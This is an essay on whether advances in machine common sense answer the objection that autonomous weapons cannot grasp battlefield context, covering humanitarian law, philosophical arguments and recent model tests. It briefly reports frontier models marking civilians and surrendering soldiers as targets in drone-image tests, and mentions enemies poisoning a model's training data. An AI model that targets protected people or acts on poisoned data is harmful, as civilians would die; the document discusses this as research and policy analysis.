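# Whether progress in machine common sense answers the objection that autonomous weapons cannot understand a battlefield

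## The objection and what it asks of a machine

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Critics object to such weapons on several grounds, including that nobody could fairly take the blame for an unlawful killing and that wars would become easier to start. Another, the understanding objection, is that machines should not choose human targets because they cannot grasp the context that makes an attack right or wrong. Since critics first raised this objection, AI systems have learned to pass most tests of everyday physical and social reasoning, and people who follow the debate disagree about how much of the objection that progress answers.

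A scene in Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) shows what "grasping context" involves. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, describes a child crouching at the side of a war-torn street. The child may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The four cases could look almost the same in a single photograph. The clues that distinguish them are in the child's surroundings and the minutes before, such as freshly dug earth, a ball in the gutter, neighbours who have all gone indoors, or a burst of gunfire a moment ago. A soldier who takes these in and draws the right conclusion has grasped the context.

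In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman defines moral understanding as, roughly, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and give them their proper weight in making a choice. An observer can do the first without the second, for example by spotting the wire in the child's hand but treating a frightened ten-year-old exactly like an adult fighter.

### The legal rules

Much of this context is also a matter of law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, sets out the relevant rules in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

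The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether an act counts as taking part can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the other side is a lawful target while that participation lasts.

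The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying the same kind of object changes as the wider battle develops.

Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat (French for "out of the fight"), meaning someone who has surrendered, been captured, or been left defenceless by wounds or unconsciousness. But states have never agreed on one legal sign of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC also points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to raise both hands may look to a sensor much like a soldier about to shoulder one.

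How much of this a weapon needs to handle depends heavily on the target. An incoming missile is a military object wherever it flies, and it cannot surrender. Tanks and warships are nearly as easy to classify, although people may be standing near a tank. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is much harder to classify, because fleeing families drive the same model. Uniformed soldiers are easy to recognise, but any of them may be wounded or surrendering, and that can change within seconds. Fighters without uniforms among civilians are the hardest targets, because judging them depends almost entirely on their conduct and intent.

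Armed forces have mostly limited autonomous weapons to easy cases. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. The weapons can be as simple as a landmine, which fits the definition because the victim's footstep sets it off and no human chooses the victim.

### Common sense and the frame problem

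Telling the four children apart takes common-sense reasoning, meaning the everyday inferences about objects, people and norms that most adults make without instruction. Physical common sense includes knowing that a small child cannot carry a heavy artillery shell across a road, and that a wire that disappears into loose soil continues underneath it. Social common sense concerns what people want, know and feel. Children at play tend to look at a toy or at each other, and a street that empties in the middle of market day suggests that the neighbours know of a danger. Moral common sense is a grasp of what counts for and against an act, including points that no one thinks to write into an order. For example, a boy whom armed men have forced to carry a bomb is also their victim.

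Early attempts to give machines this ability ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant in a situation without checking everything. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, explains it through a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. Engineers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of each action before it acts. The bomb explodes while this robot is still deducing that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The next robot is programmed to identify which consequences matter, but it spends all its time working through the ones that do not.

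Suppose that an autonomous weapon over a town detects a man with a rifle entering a clinic. An attack would have countless consequences, from scattering the pigeons on the roof to possibly killing the patients. A soldier would never consider the pigeons, but a machine that works through every consequence would, and it would still be computing after the man had left. A machine that checks only a short fixed list would fire if nobody had put clinics on the list. Klincewicz raises this dilemma for the "ethical governor" of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, a proposed program that would let a robot fire only when a set of conditions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement held. The governor also has to identify which facts about the scene bear on those conditions, which is harder than checking them, and Klincewicz thinks Arkin's design leaves that step to "a bit of magic".

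Klincewicz adds a second difficulty. In Dennett's story, the word "wagon" in the robot's program already refers to the wagon in the room. A real weapon would have to use sensor readings to connect its symbols itself to the rifles, brooms and children they stand for. Philosophers call this connection grounding.

The frame problem, in this strict form, affects machines that reason by applying rules to symbols. Klincewicz allowed that networks working by statistical association might escape it, but judged in 2015 that sophisticated programs of that kind were still only "a promissory note". That judgement is now out of date, because today's language models are networks of this kind.

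### How the models work

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue text, and then usually to follow instructions. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers of arithmetic. In most current models, many of those layers compute how strongly each earlier token should affect each later one, a step called attention. The network then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. During training, the network predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make the true next token more probable. Further training on sample answers, and on scores for the model's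 own answers, turns the network into an assistant. No programmer enters a rule that clinics matter, so if the word "clinic" early in a description changes the model's advice about an attack, it does so because training has set the numbers that way. The model learns what is relevant rather than deducing it, and it is uncertain whether what it has learned will apply correctly to scenes unlike the training text.

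A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In a common design, software divides the picture into small square patches, and a separate network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another trained component converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, so that the model can process patches and words in one sequence. The model is trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, then on questions and answers about pictures. Video usually enters as a series of still frames. An image 448 pixels wide and high, cut into patches of 14 pixels, gives 1,024 patches, but a distant person 28 pixels tall is only two patches high. The output is a sentence, such as "The child seems to be playing with a toy car." A weapon would need another program to turn that sentence into a decision to fire or hold fire.

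### The argument, and who disputes which step

The understanding objection can now be set out as an argument.

1. Rightly choosing whom to attack requires grasping the morally relevant context.
2. Machines lack that grasp.
3. Nothing else, such as limits on place, time and target type, can stand in for it.
4. So machines should not choose human targets.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises. The first is only that a grasp of context is necessary for choosing rightly, which doesn't imply that it is enough. In a long firefight in 2009, with radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointing the same way, Ramos authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Human understanding did not prevent the mistake. Such cases don't refute the first premise, but they weaken any suggestion that keeping a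 human in charge settles the matter.

Supporters of the objection accept all three premises but mean different things by the second. Some mean that machines lack the grasp in principle, so that no improvement could supply it. Ramos is close to this position, holding that machines in ground combat lack judgment, not data or computing power. Others make an empirical claim about what machines can do, which tests could overturn. According to Schieman, the critic Noel Sharkey makes a case of this sort, arguing that autonomous weapons, at least as they exist today, are poor at telling combatants from non-combatants and struggle to judge proportionality. If that is the whole objection, it has to be checked again whenever the machines improve.

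Optimists deny that machines must lack what good targeting requires. The best known, Arkin, thinks machines might make better moral decisions about killing in war than people do, partly because fear, anger and exhaustion would not affect them.

One can also reject the first premise, that a weapon must grasp context. On this view, the child by the road is owed a correct outcome, and a weapon that reliably spares children need not understand why it should. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, offers some support for this position by challenging all criticisms based on machines not being human, including the criticism that they lack human understanding. A reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), defends the critics on different grounds. It argues that lawmakers designed the law of war around human capacities and limitations, so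 one can doubt that machines fit it without believing that soldiers are especially good. This seems a fair point about the burden of proof, but it does not show that a machine with a better record than soldiers would be unlawful.

The remaining option is to reject the third premise and limit the weapon's use so that it doesn't need to understand the battlefield. A weapon that operates for ten minutes over empty sea and reacts only to incoming missiles doesn't need to tell one child from another, because a person has already chosen a setting without children.

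### The ICRC's position

The ICRC takes that last route for objects but rejects it for people, and its position is the best-known institutional version of the objection. It reasons that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The user must therefore judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. That is feasible when the target's legal status will probably stay the same until the strike, as it will for a warship, but a soldier may have surrendered by then.

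The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, along with any whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, away from civilians, with limits on area, duration and number of strikes, and with a human able to intervene wherever feasible. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss such rules, ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge of further talks to develop rules within two years, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The pledge did not include the clear mandate to negotiate binding rules that the ICRC (2026) had wanted. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC,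 2026), published on the organisation's law and policy blog on 3 December, returned to the ban on weapons that target people.

Better machine common sense would affect only some parts of this position. When the ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret an ambiguous gesture, it means a device that compares sensor readings with a generalised "target profile", such as a shape or a heat signature. A vision-language model works quite differently, and researchers can test how well it interprets gestures. But the ICRC also holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that duty to a machine process, however capable, and test scores are irrelevant to that claim. The demand for predictability may even count against the newer systems, because the ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects,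 and language and vision-language models acquired whatever common sense they have through machine learning.

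## The view that no machine could understand a battlefield

Objections to a weapon's crude sensors or easily confused software apply to one generation of machines, and engineers may fix those faults. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that better engineering could not answer. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they defended two in-principle claims. The first is that machines cannot exercise moral judgment, and the second is that a machine could not kill for the right reasons even if all its decisions were correct. In *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), John Danaher quotes them as saying that, if they are right, their claims hold "for future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

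### Judgment without a rulebook

The argument about moral judgment is short.

1. No set of rules captures moral judgment.
2. Machines can only follow rules.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

Philosophers call the claim about rules the anti-codifiability thesis, and its best-known source is John McDowell's 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason". McDowell takes from Aristotle the idea that even the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He argues that however subtle the code, there will be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

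A story told by Paul Scharre, who once led a US Army reconnaissance team, closely fits this view. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports that his team was near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when a girl of perhaps five or six circled them with a herd of goats. They realised that she was reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre understood the rules of war to allow them to shoot her, but the team treated that as out of the question.

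A programmer who heard Scharre's story could add a rule against firing on small children, even those who help the enemy. But suppose that armed men have strapped a bomb to the next child and sent her towards a crowded clinic. The new rule may now need an exception, and that exception will have further exceptions. McDowell claims that the exceptions never end. Scharre's story can't prove that, because it shows only that one rule was incomplete. McDowell's claim is plausible mainly because nobody has produced a moral code that doesn't keep needing exceptions.

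Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and defends moral particularism, the view that moral judgment always concerns the particular case and that general principles play no part in it. The same fact can count for an act in one setting and against it in another. If a man is running at a checkpoint, that may be a reason to stop him, but if shells are landing behind him, it may be a reason to let him through. Margaret Little, another particularist, thinks the skill of moral judgment lies in how people see a situation. A cruel person and a kind one may both believe that cruelty is bad and still see the same scene differently, and no finite, usable list of statements would convey to the cruel person what the kind one sees.

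One doesn't have to be a particularist to accept the first premise. W. D. Ross believed in general duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, but offered no formula for cases where they conflict. He thought a person has to study the situation until they reach a considered opinion. Weighing proportionality in war also takes judgment because there is no formula for it. If applying rules always takes judgment, giving a machine more rules will not give it judgment.

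### What the argument owes to Dreyfus

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser spend much less effort on the premise that machines can only follow rules. They rely largely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising artificial intelligence research in the 1960s. Dreyfus attacked the assumption that a computer following formal rules could reproduce any human skill. In his account, expert drivers and chess players have learned from experience to respond to the whole situation rather than consult rules, and most of what they know is tacit. A soldier who feels that a street is wrong before noticing that the shops have closed has this kind of knowledge, and could not state it as a rule for a programmer to use.

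Dreyfus traced the mistake to a deeper assumption that the world consists of separate facts that one could list without reference to context. Purves and his co-authors treat the belief in moral codes as one instance of it.

This criticism was largely right about the programs of Dreyfus's time. Researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the programs failed in situations that nobody had foreseen. But no one writes moral rules into a language model. Danaher raised this difficulty in 2015, pointing out that machine learning would let a machine infer its own principles from large sets of sample cases.

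### Is a trained network only a longer rule?

One answer is that the argument doesn't apply to machines that learn by training. A language model learns from an enormous number of descriptions of what people did and what others thought of it. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of principles. McDowell's virtuous person also learns mainly from upbringing and example. If so, the anti-codifiability thesis counts against Arkin's "ethical governor", which would check a list of conditions before firing, but not against a network. It may even favour the network, because if moral knowledge doesn't consist of rules, a machine that learns from cases has a better chance of acquiring it.

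On the opposite view, a trained network is still a rule, though an extremely long one. Its numbers stay fixed once training ends, and the computer multiplies and adds them in a set order. Given enough time, a clerk could do the same arithmetic with a pencil and get the same probabilities for the next word without knowing what the question was about. This is mechanical application of a rule, so McDowell's prediction that such a procedure will get some case wrong should hold. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, makes the related argument that the restrictions of their coding prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents.

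Both answers describe the network correctly, but they use "rule" in different senses. McDowell, Dancy and Little deny that anyone can state moral judgment as principles for another person to apply. The clerk's instructions are not such principles, since none of them mentions children or surrender. To rule out the network, the objector needs a much stronger thesis, that no mechanical process could produce moral judgment, and the failure of moral codes does not support it. The stronger thesis also threatens human judgment, because if a large enough computer could simulate the physical processes in a soldier's brain, the soldier's judgment would come from a very long procedure too. Danaher makes a related point when he mentions brain emulation, the copying of a brain's workings into a computer, as another way to avoid having to write principles down.

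The objector can reply that brains do something no computation could reproduce, or that judgment requires conscious experience. Purves and his co-authors considered the second possibility, and noted that only a minority of philosophers of mind thought a robot could have experience like ours. They may be right about robots. But the argument would then depend on consciousness, and it would hardly matter whether anyone can write morality down.

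A year later, two of the three authors, Jenkins and Purves (2016), explored a further problem with relying on consciousness. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* argues that people will have serious difficulty programming machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious. A machine without consciousness would probably lack capacities, such as empathy, on which human moral decisions depend. A robustly intelligent machine might have them, but it might then also have moral standing, in which case its makers would have created someone to do their bidding, which for a weapon would be close to conscription. The dilemma gives critics a reason to object even if conscious machines turn out to be possible, but that reason concerns the machine's moral standing rather than its understanding.

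In the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks can learn without being given rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs, desires and bodies. A network might learn from thousands of examples that children are not targets, then fail to apply this to a child wearing a dead soldier's helmet. Researchers can test for this failure by showing the network photographs of children in helmets and checking its answers.

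### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would object to autonomous weapons even if the machines always reached the verdict a wise soldier would reach. Their argument starts from the requirement of right intention in just war theory, the body of thought about when and how people may fight. Dombrovszki (2021) explains in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the tradition applies this requirement to the decision to go to war, while the three philosophers extend it to everything a soldier does on the battlefield. They hold that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. Their other premise, as Madock (2024) summarises it in *Robot warfare*, is that an autonomous weapon does not act for any reasons at all. On their view, it therefore violates the requirement each time it kills.

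Purves and his co-authors say that machines have no reasons for what they do, because acting for a reason requires mental attitudes, which they think machines lack. On one common account, a belief and a desire together cause the act. A guard fires, for example, because he wants to protect the patients in a clinic and believes that a gunman is about to shoot them. On another account, the person has to take some fact as counting in favour of the act, which is also a mental attitude.

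They support the moral premise with two imagined soldiers. The first is a sociopath whose country is defending itself against invasion. He doesn't see harm to other people as a reason against doing anything, though he is not a sadist. He enlists, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills large numbers of enemy soldiers while respecting distinction and proportionality. The second soldier is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group, and who gets his chance when a country populated mainly by that group invades his own. He too kills only lawful targets, but he kills them out of hatred.

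The racist and the sociopath both do what a good soldier would do in their place, yet most people feel that something is wrong. Purves and his co-authors attribute this feeling to the men's reasons for acting. The racist acts on vile reasons, while the sociopath lacks moral ones, which makes him the closer parallel to a machine. They accept that armies cannot screen out every sociopath. Recruiting sociopaths in large numbers as a matter of policy would be different, and they think that deploying autonomous weapons would resemble that.

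But the feeling may come from distrust. In real life a man who is indifferent to suffering is dangerous, so readers may still distrust him even after being told that he obeys every rule. A machine with a long record of good conduct wouldn't deserve the same distrust. Schwarz and Renic, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, fear that systematic, dispassionate killing leads to more violence, but that is a worry about consequences, which the sociopath case is supposed to set aside.

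### Why perfect performance would not answer it

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish three kinds of mistake. A weapon makes an empirical mistake if it takes a broom for a rifle, a practical mistake if it fires a second too late, and a moral mistake if it does not act on the right moral considerations. They concede that machines may come to make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, and a machine without moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. According to the right-reasons argument, something would still be wrong with the machine's conduct even if it never picked such a target, because the fault is in how it decides.

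The paper claims that there is always a strong moral reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but it does not argue for an absolute prohibition. Other reasons can outweigh this one, for example if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. The paper applies this view to landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. It would still be a moral improvement in one respect, because it would spare civilians, which an ordinary mine cannot do.

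Better machines could therefore never remove this objection, but they could add to the reasons weighed against it. Even a reader who accepts the whole argument still needs to know how often soldiers and machines each kill the wrong people.

Madock imagines a war in which machines fight on both sides, in a zone without civilians, between nations that have agreed to accept the result. No one dies, so the war must be permissible, yet on Madock's reading the right-reasons argument forbids it. Madock seems to overlook that the argument concerns machines that decide to kill people, and these machines kill nobody. Even if the argument did apply, its defenders could say that saving every soldier's life outweighs their objection.

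Dombrovszki's better argument is that commanders give the orders and answer for them, so it may be enough for commanders to have the right intention. Militaries want machines that carry out orders without moral feelings of their own, and Dombrovszki considers the likeness to the sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". Young, in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022), compares the machine with real soldiers, who are likely to act for the right reasons but may act for wrong ones, such as revenge. Young argues that a weapon incapable of acting for a wrong reason is morally preferable. Simpson, in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), rejects the in-principle argument as unsound.

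Language models have also made the premise that machines have no reasons more open to dispute than it was in 2015. If a model generates advice to hold fire "because the figure is a child", and the advice changes when someone deletes the child from the description, the child's presence in the description affects the output roughly as a reason should. A defender of the premise can answer that a thermostat responds to temperature without having reasons. Whether a model's internal states count as attitudes depends on which theory of mind one accepts, and more correct answers from the model won't settle the question.

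In the later paper *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins hold that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. On their account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand the value of the lives they take.

### A platoon leader's version

Ramos reaches a similar view from experience of combat. Ramos grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But in close combat on the ground, where enemies hide among civilians and try to deceive, Ramos argues that AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do", however much data and computing power it has. In this account, a computer processes arrays of pixels and compares them with statistical patterns it has learned, rather than seeing a child, a rifle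 or a broom.

That is a fair description of the machinery, but a physiologist could also describe a soldier's eye as a sheet of cells responding to light. Describing the parts doesn't settle the question of grounding, which is whether learned patterns can connect with real children and rifles. Ramos also says that soldiers go beyond observation when they infer intent, consider context, assess behaviour and weigh social cues. Researchers can test machines on all of these, so anyone who holds that judgment is something more needs to say what it is. In *The Logos and Limits of Artificial Cognition*, Annett and Giordano (2025) likewise urge people to work out what judging is before they hand it to machines.

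Ramos's own mistake in 2009 makes it harder to accept that no machine could understand a battlefield. Misleading reports may have been at least partly to blame for that order to fire, or the reports may have been good enough and Ramos misjudged them. Ramos adds that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos thus allows that a machine might have noticed something relevant that experienced soldiers missed, which is a large part of grasping context.

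The mistake was not an isolated one. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. The CNA figure doesn't show how often soldiers misjudge, because it leaves out the times when someone looked again and held fire. It also doesn't refute Ramos, since people who have judgment can still make mistakes. But it does mean that Ramos needs to compare soldiers with machines, which a story about soldiers alone can't do.

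### What would change the verdict?

Ramos moves between claims about what AI could never do and claims about what is difficult for "modern AI", as do many people who raise the objection. One way to tell which kind of claim someone is making is to ask what machine behaviour would change their verdict. The claim is empirical if they name a performance, such as sparing surrendering soldiers as reliably as trained infantry do in long and realistic trials, and in principle if they answer that no behaviour would. It is best to ask before the results come in, because it is easy to raise the standard afterwards. Someone who answers that no behaviour would change their verdict can no longer cite machines' blunders as support, because they have already said that machines' successes would not count against the claim.

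Robert Sparrow makes the empirical claim in *Robots and respect* that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical "for the foreseeable future". Sparrow adds that the criticisms reviewed up to that point do not show machines to be inherently incapable of telling targets from civilians. If machines could tell them apart well enough, this objection would lose its basis. Sparrow also argues that such weapons fail to show respect for the people they kill, a problem that better discrimination would not solve. Jenkins and Purves reject the argument from respect in a reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), arguing that accepted weapons are no different.

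In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object in principle to autonomous weapons, "even if they outperform humans" in following the rules of war. Those rules permit soldiers to kill legitimate targets but do not require it, and Shany and Shereshevsky regard the human freedom to hold back as essential to dignity. Scharre's team used that freedom when it spared the girl with the goats. One of their supporting reasons is empirical, however. They expect autonomous weapons to use force systematically to the full extent the law allows, but engineers might build one that held fire on child lookouts. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that programmed restraint is not a choice. That objection concerns choice, so it would apply even to a machine that understood the scene perfectly.

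The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots makes both kinds of claim in a statement that Danaher quotes. It says that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line", an objection that no level of performance seems able to answer. It also says that robots would lack judgment and the ability to understand context, and "as a result" would not meet the requirements of the laws of war. A weapon that met those requirements in trials demanding enough to convince the campaign's lawyers would disprove the second claim but not the moral objection.

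## The view that machines cannot do it yet

As an empirical claim, the understanding objection is that machines cannot yet read a battlefield well enough to choose human targets. An early and influential version is *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They thought that a robot with cameras, infrared and other sensors might be able to detect that something was a human, but not much else. Even with excellent sensors, it would lack a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition program. They found none in the laws of war, which appeal to common sense or define a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

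Their example of a weapon that lacks context is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, then attacks if its database doesn't list the signal as friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a hospital.

Sharkey and Suchman thought robots might manage some visual discrimination in narrow settings within 50 years. But they wrote that human-level discrimination, with common sense and awareness of the wider situation, "may prove computationally intractable". Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no real computer could finish. Sharkey and Suchman did not prove that reading a battlefield is such a problem, and said only that no research suggested otherwise. A machine can avoid some intractable calculations by making good guesses, which is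 presumably how soldiers cope. The 50-year timetable now looks too pessimistic, since vision-language models can already describe what people in an ordinary photograph are wearing and doing.

Sharkey and Suchman also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. Suppose a sniper is firing from the roof of a block of flats. The easy problem is to choose a munition and aim it so that it harms as few residents as possible. The hard problem is to decide whether to use force at all. That depends on how much the sniper matters to the battle and whether the strike would turn the neighbourhood against the army, and they regard the list of such questions as open-ended. They want accountable human commanders to answer them.

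### Reading intentions

The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello explain why better cameras would not be enough for distinction either. Where soldiers cannot assume that everyone is a combatant, they have to work out who is, often by attributing intentions to people.

A farmer clearing a roadside ditch at dusk and a man burying a bomb there, both using shovels, can look the same for several minutes. The farmer may even look more suspicious, because he may run if he realises that a patrol has mistaken him for a bomber. To interpret his running correctly, an observer has to consider what he believes the soldiers believe.

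Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that a robot cannot behave ethically, even in a very simple setting, without a solution to the frame problem and a theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and want. Briggs's robot has to understand the people it works with, but a weapon would have to understand strangers, some of whom are trying to mislead it.

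Researchers could test a machine for this ability by showing it recordings of people whose intentions later became known and counting its mistakes.

### From recognising objects to reading scenes

Newer models might supply some of what Sharkey, Guarini and their co-authors found missing. These are generative AI models, which produce new content such as text or images and include language and vision-language models. Robots have mostly recognised separate objects, such as a person or a truck. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks that models trained on text, images and video together could let robots work out how people and objects are related. If a robot saw people running towards a crate, for example, the model could suggest that they were hungry civilians collecting food or fighters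 collecting ammunition.

This could help a weapon distinguish fighters from civilians, recognise soldiers who are hors de combat and estimate the harm an attack would do to bystanders. Boulanin adds that a weapon with a language model could talk to people. It might ask a soldier who has put down a rifle to step away from it, which could settle whether the soldier was surrendering. General knowledge of the world could also help a weapon handle situations its designers had not foreseen.

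All these benefits depend on the model being right, and Boulanin describes several ways in which it could be wrong:

- It could misread a scene and recommend an attack that endangers civilians.
- If its training data lacked cultural sensitivity, it could miss a sign of surrender or mistake ordinary behaviour for hostility.
- It could misunderstand a commander's spoken order and carry out a plan that the commander never intended.
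- An enemy could plant misleading material in the data from which it learns.

Unreliable common sense could even make a weapon more dangerous. Commanders know that a weapon which recognises only radars or tanks is crude, and they can keep it away from towns. They might trust a weapon that gives sensible explanations of most scenes and send it into a crowded market. It could then kill more civilians than the cruder weapon, even if it understood far more. Boulanin similarly worries that better perception will lead to more autonomy and leave commanders further removed from the battlefield.

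Engineers call this ability "scene understanding", a name that may encourage such trust. Sharkey and Suchman took the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for names that describe what programmers hope a program will do. Their main example is the "guilt" in Arkin's design for an ethical robot. It is a number that rises with each reported violation, and the weapon stops firing once the number passes a threshold. They suggest "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name.

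Models have improved a lot since Boulanin wrote in April 2025, but better models don't resolve one of his main complaints, that nobody had a formal method for evaluating how reliable generative AI is. Tests help but cannot cover every situation a weapon might meet. Boulanin therefore expected strict military standards to keep generative AI out of weapons in the near term. The shortage of people with both the security clearance and the expertise to label military training data would also slow developers. But an army under pressure may relax its standards, as Ukraine's did when it encouraged start-ups to offer AI it could field quickly.

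### A developer that says its models are not ready

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a similar view in a dispute with the US Department of War, which wanted AI companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive refused to permit two uses, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. He wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. But he allowed that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable.

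The other use was mass domestic surveillance, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values. Making the model more accurate would not answer that objection and might strengthen it. The objection to autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends mostly on what "today's technology" can do. Amodei also wanted proper oversight and guardrails, which he said did not exist yet.

Anthropic does not seem to have changed its position during the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to the court's opinion, the company loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its ban on "lethal autonomous warfare". The department responded to the refusal by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company lost its challenge to one such designation in a federal appeals court on 25 September, as ABC News reported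 in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Amodei's statement contains no test results, but two later sets of tests partly support it. In September, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and other leading models could do some simulated military tasks well, but none could reliably do the hardest versions. Those tests did not cover telling civilians from fighters. In November, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that frontier models marking targets in mostly computer-generated drone images often marked civilians and surrendering soldiers, although the testers did not specifically measure targeting accuracy. A model may mark a surrendering soldier because it missed the raised hands, or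 because it saw them and ignored them.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, thinks that talk of companies' "red lines" distracts from how inaccurate generative AI is. Khlaaf doubts that it can handle the new situations that arise in war, and says that hallucinations (outputs a model has made up) are inherent to models that work with probabilities. This is close to claiming that the problem cannot be solved even in principle. But even if some hallucinations are unavoidable, the rate could be one in ten answers or one in ten million, so it has to be measured.

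### A ban until the errors are predictable

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that generative AI should not control, direct, guide or govern any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. This moratorium would also cover weapons with a human supervisor. Cummings expects frequent false information to overload supervisors, who might then follow the machine's recommendations without question because they have so little time.

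Cummings distinguishes four levels of reasoning, each handling more uncertainty than the one before. Keeping a drone stable in flight takes skill, and flying a set route to take photographs means following rules. Existing automation does both well. When no rule fits, the drone needs knowledge to make a new plan. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and its operators could not step in because of the delay in the remote link.

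The highest level is expertise, which people need when a problem has no obvious solution and many unknowns. During the Gulf War of 1991, a sign in English outside an Iraqi plant identified it as a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant and said it was really making biological weapons. Whoever decided to bomb it had to consider whether the plant had ever produced milk, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. People still disagree about whether the plant was a legitimate target.

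Much of Cummings's evidence that generative AI cannot reason at these levels concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One study that Cummings cites found that GPT-4 made successful plans in only about 12% of attempts without significant human help. Such figures are weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

The point about prediction has held up better. Cummings doesn't think anyone can eliminate hallucinations, but hopes researchers can learn which conditions make them likely. If a weapon's model made most of its mistakes in fog, a commander could keep the weapon out of fog, but no such precaution would be possible with a model that made fewer mistakes in no discernible pattern.

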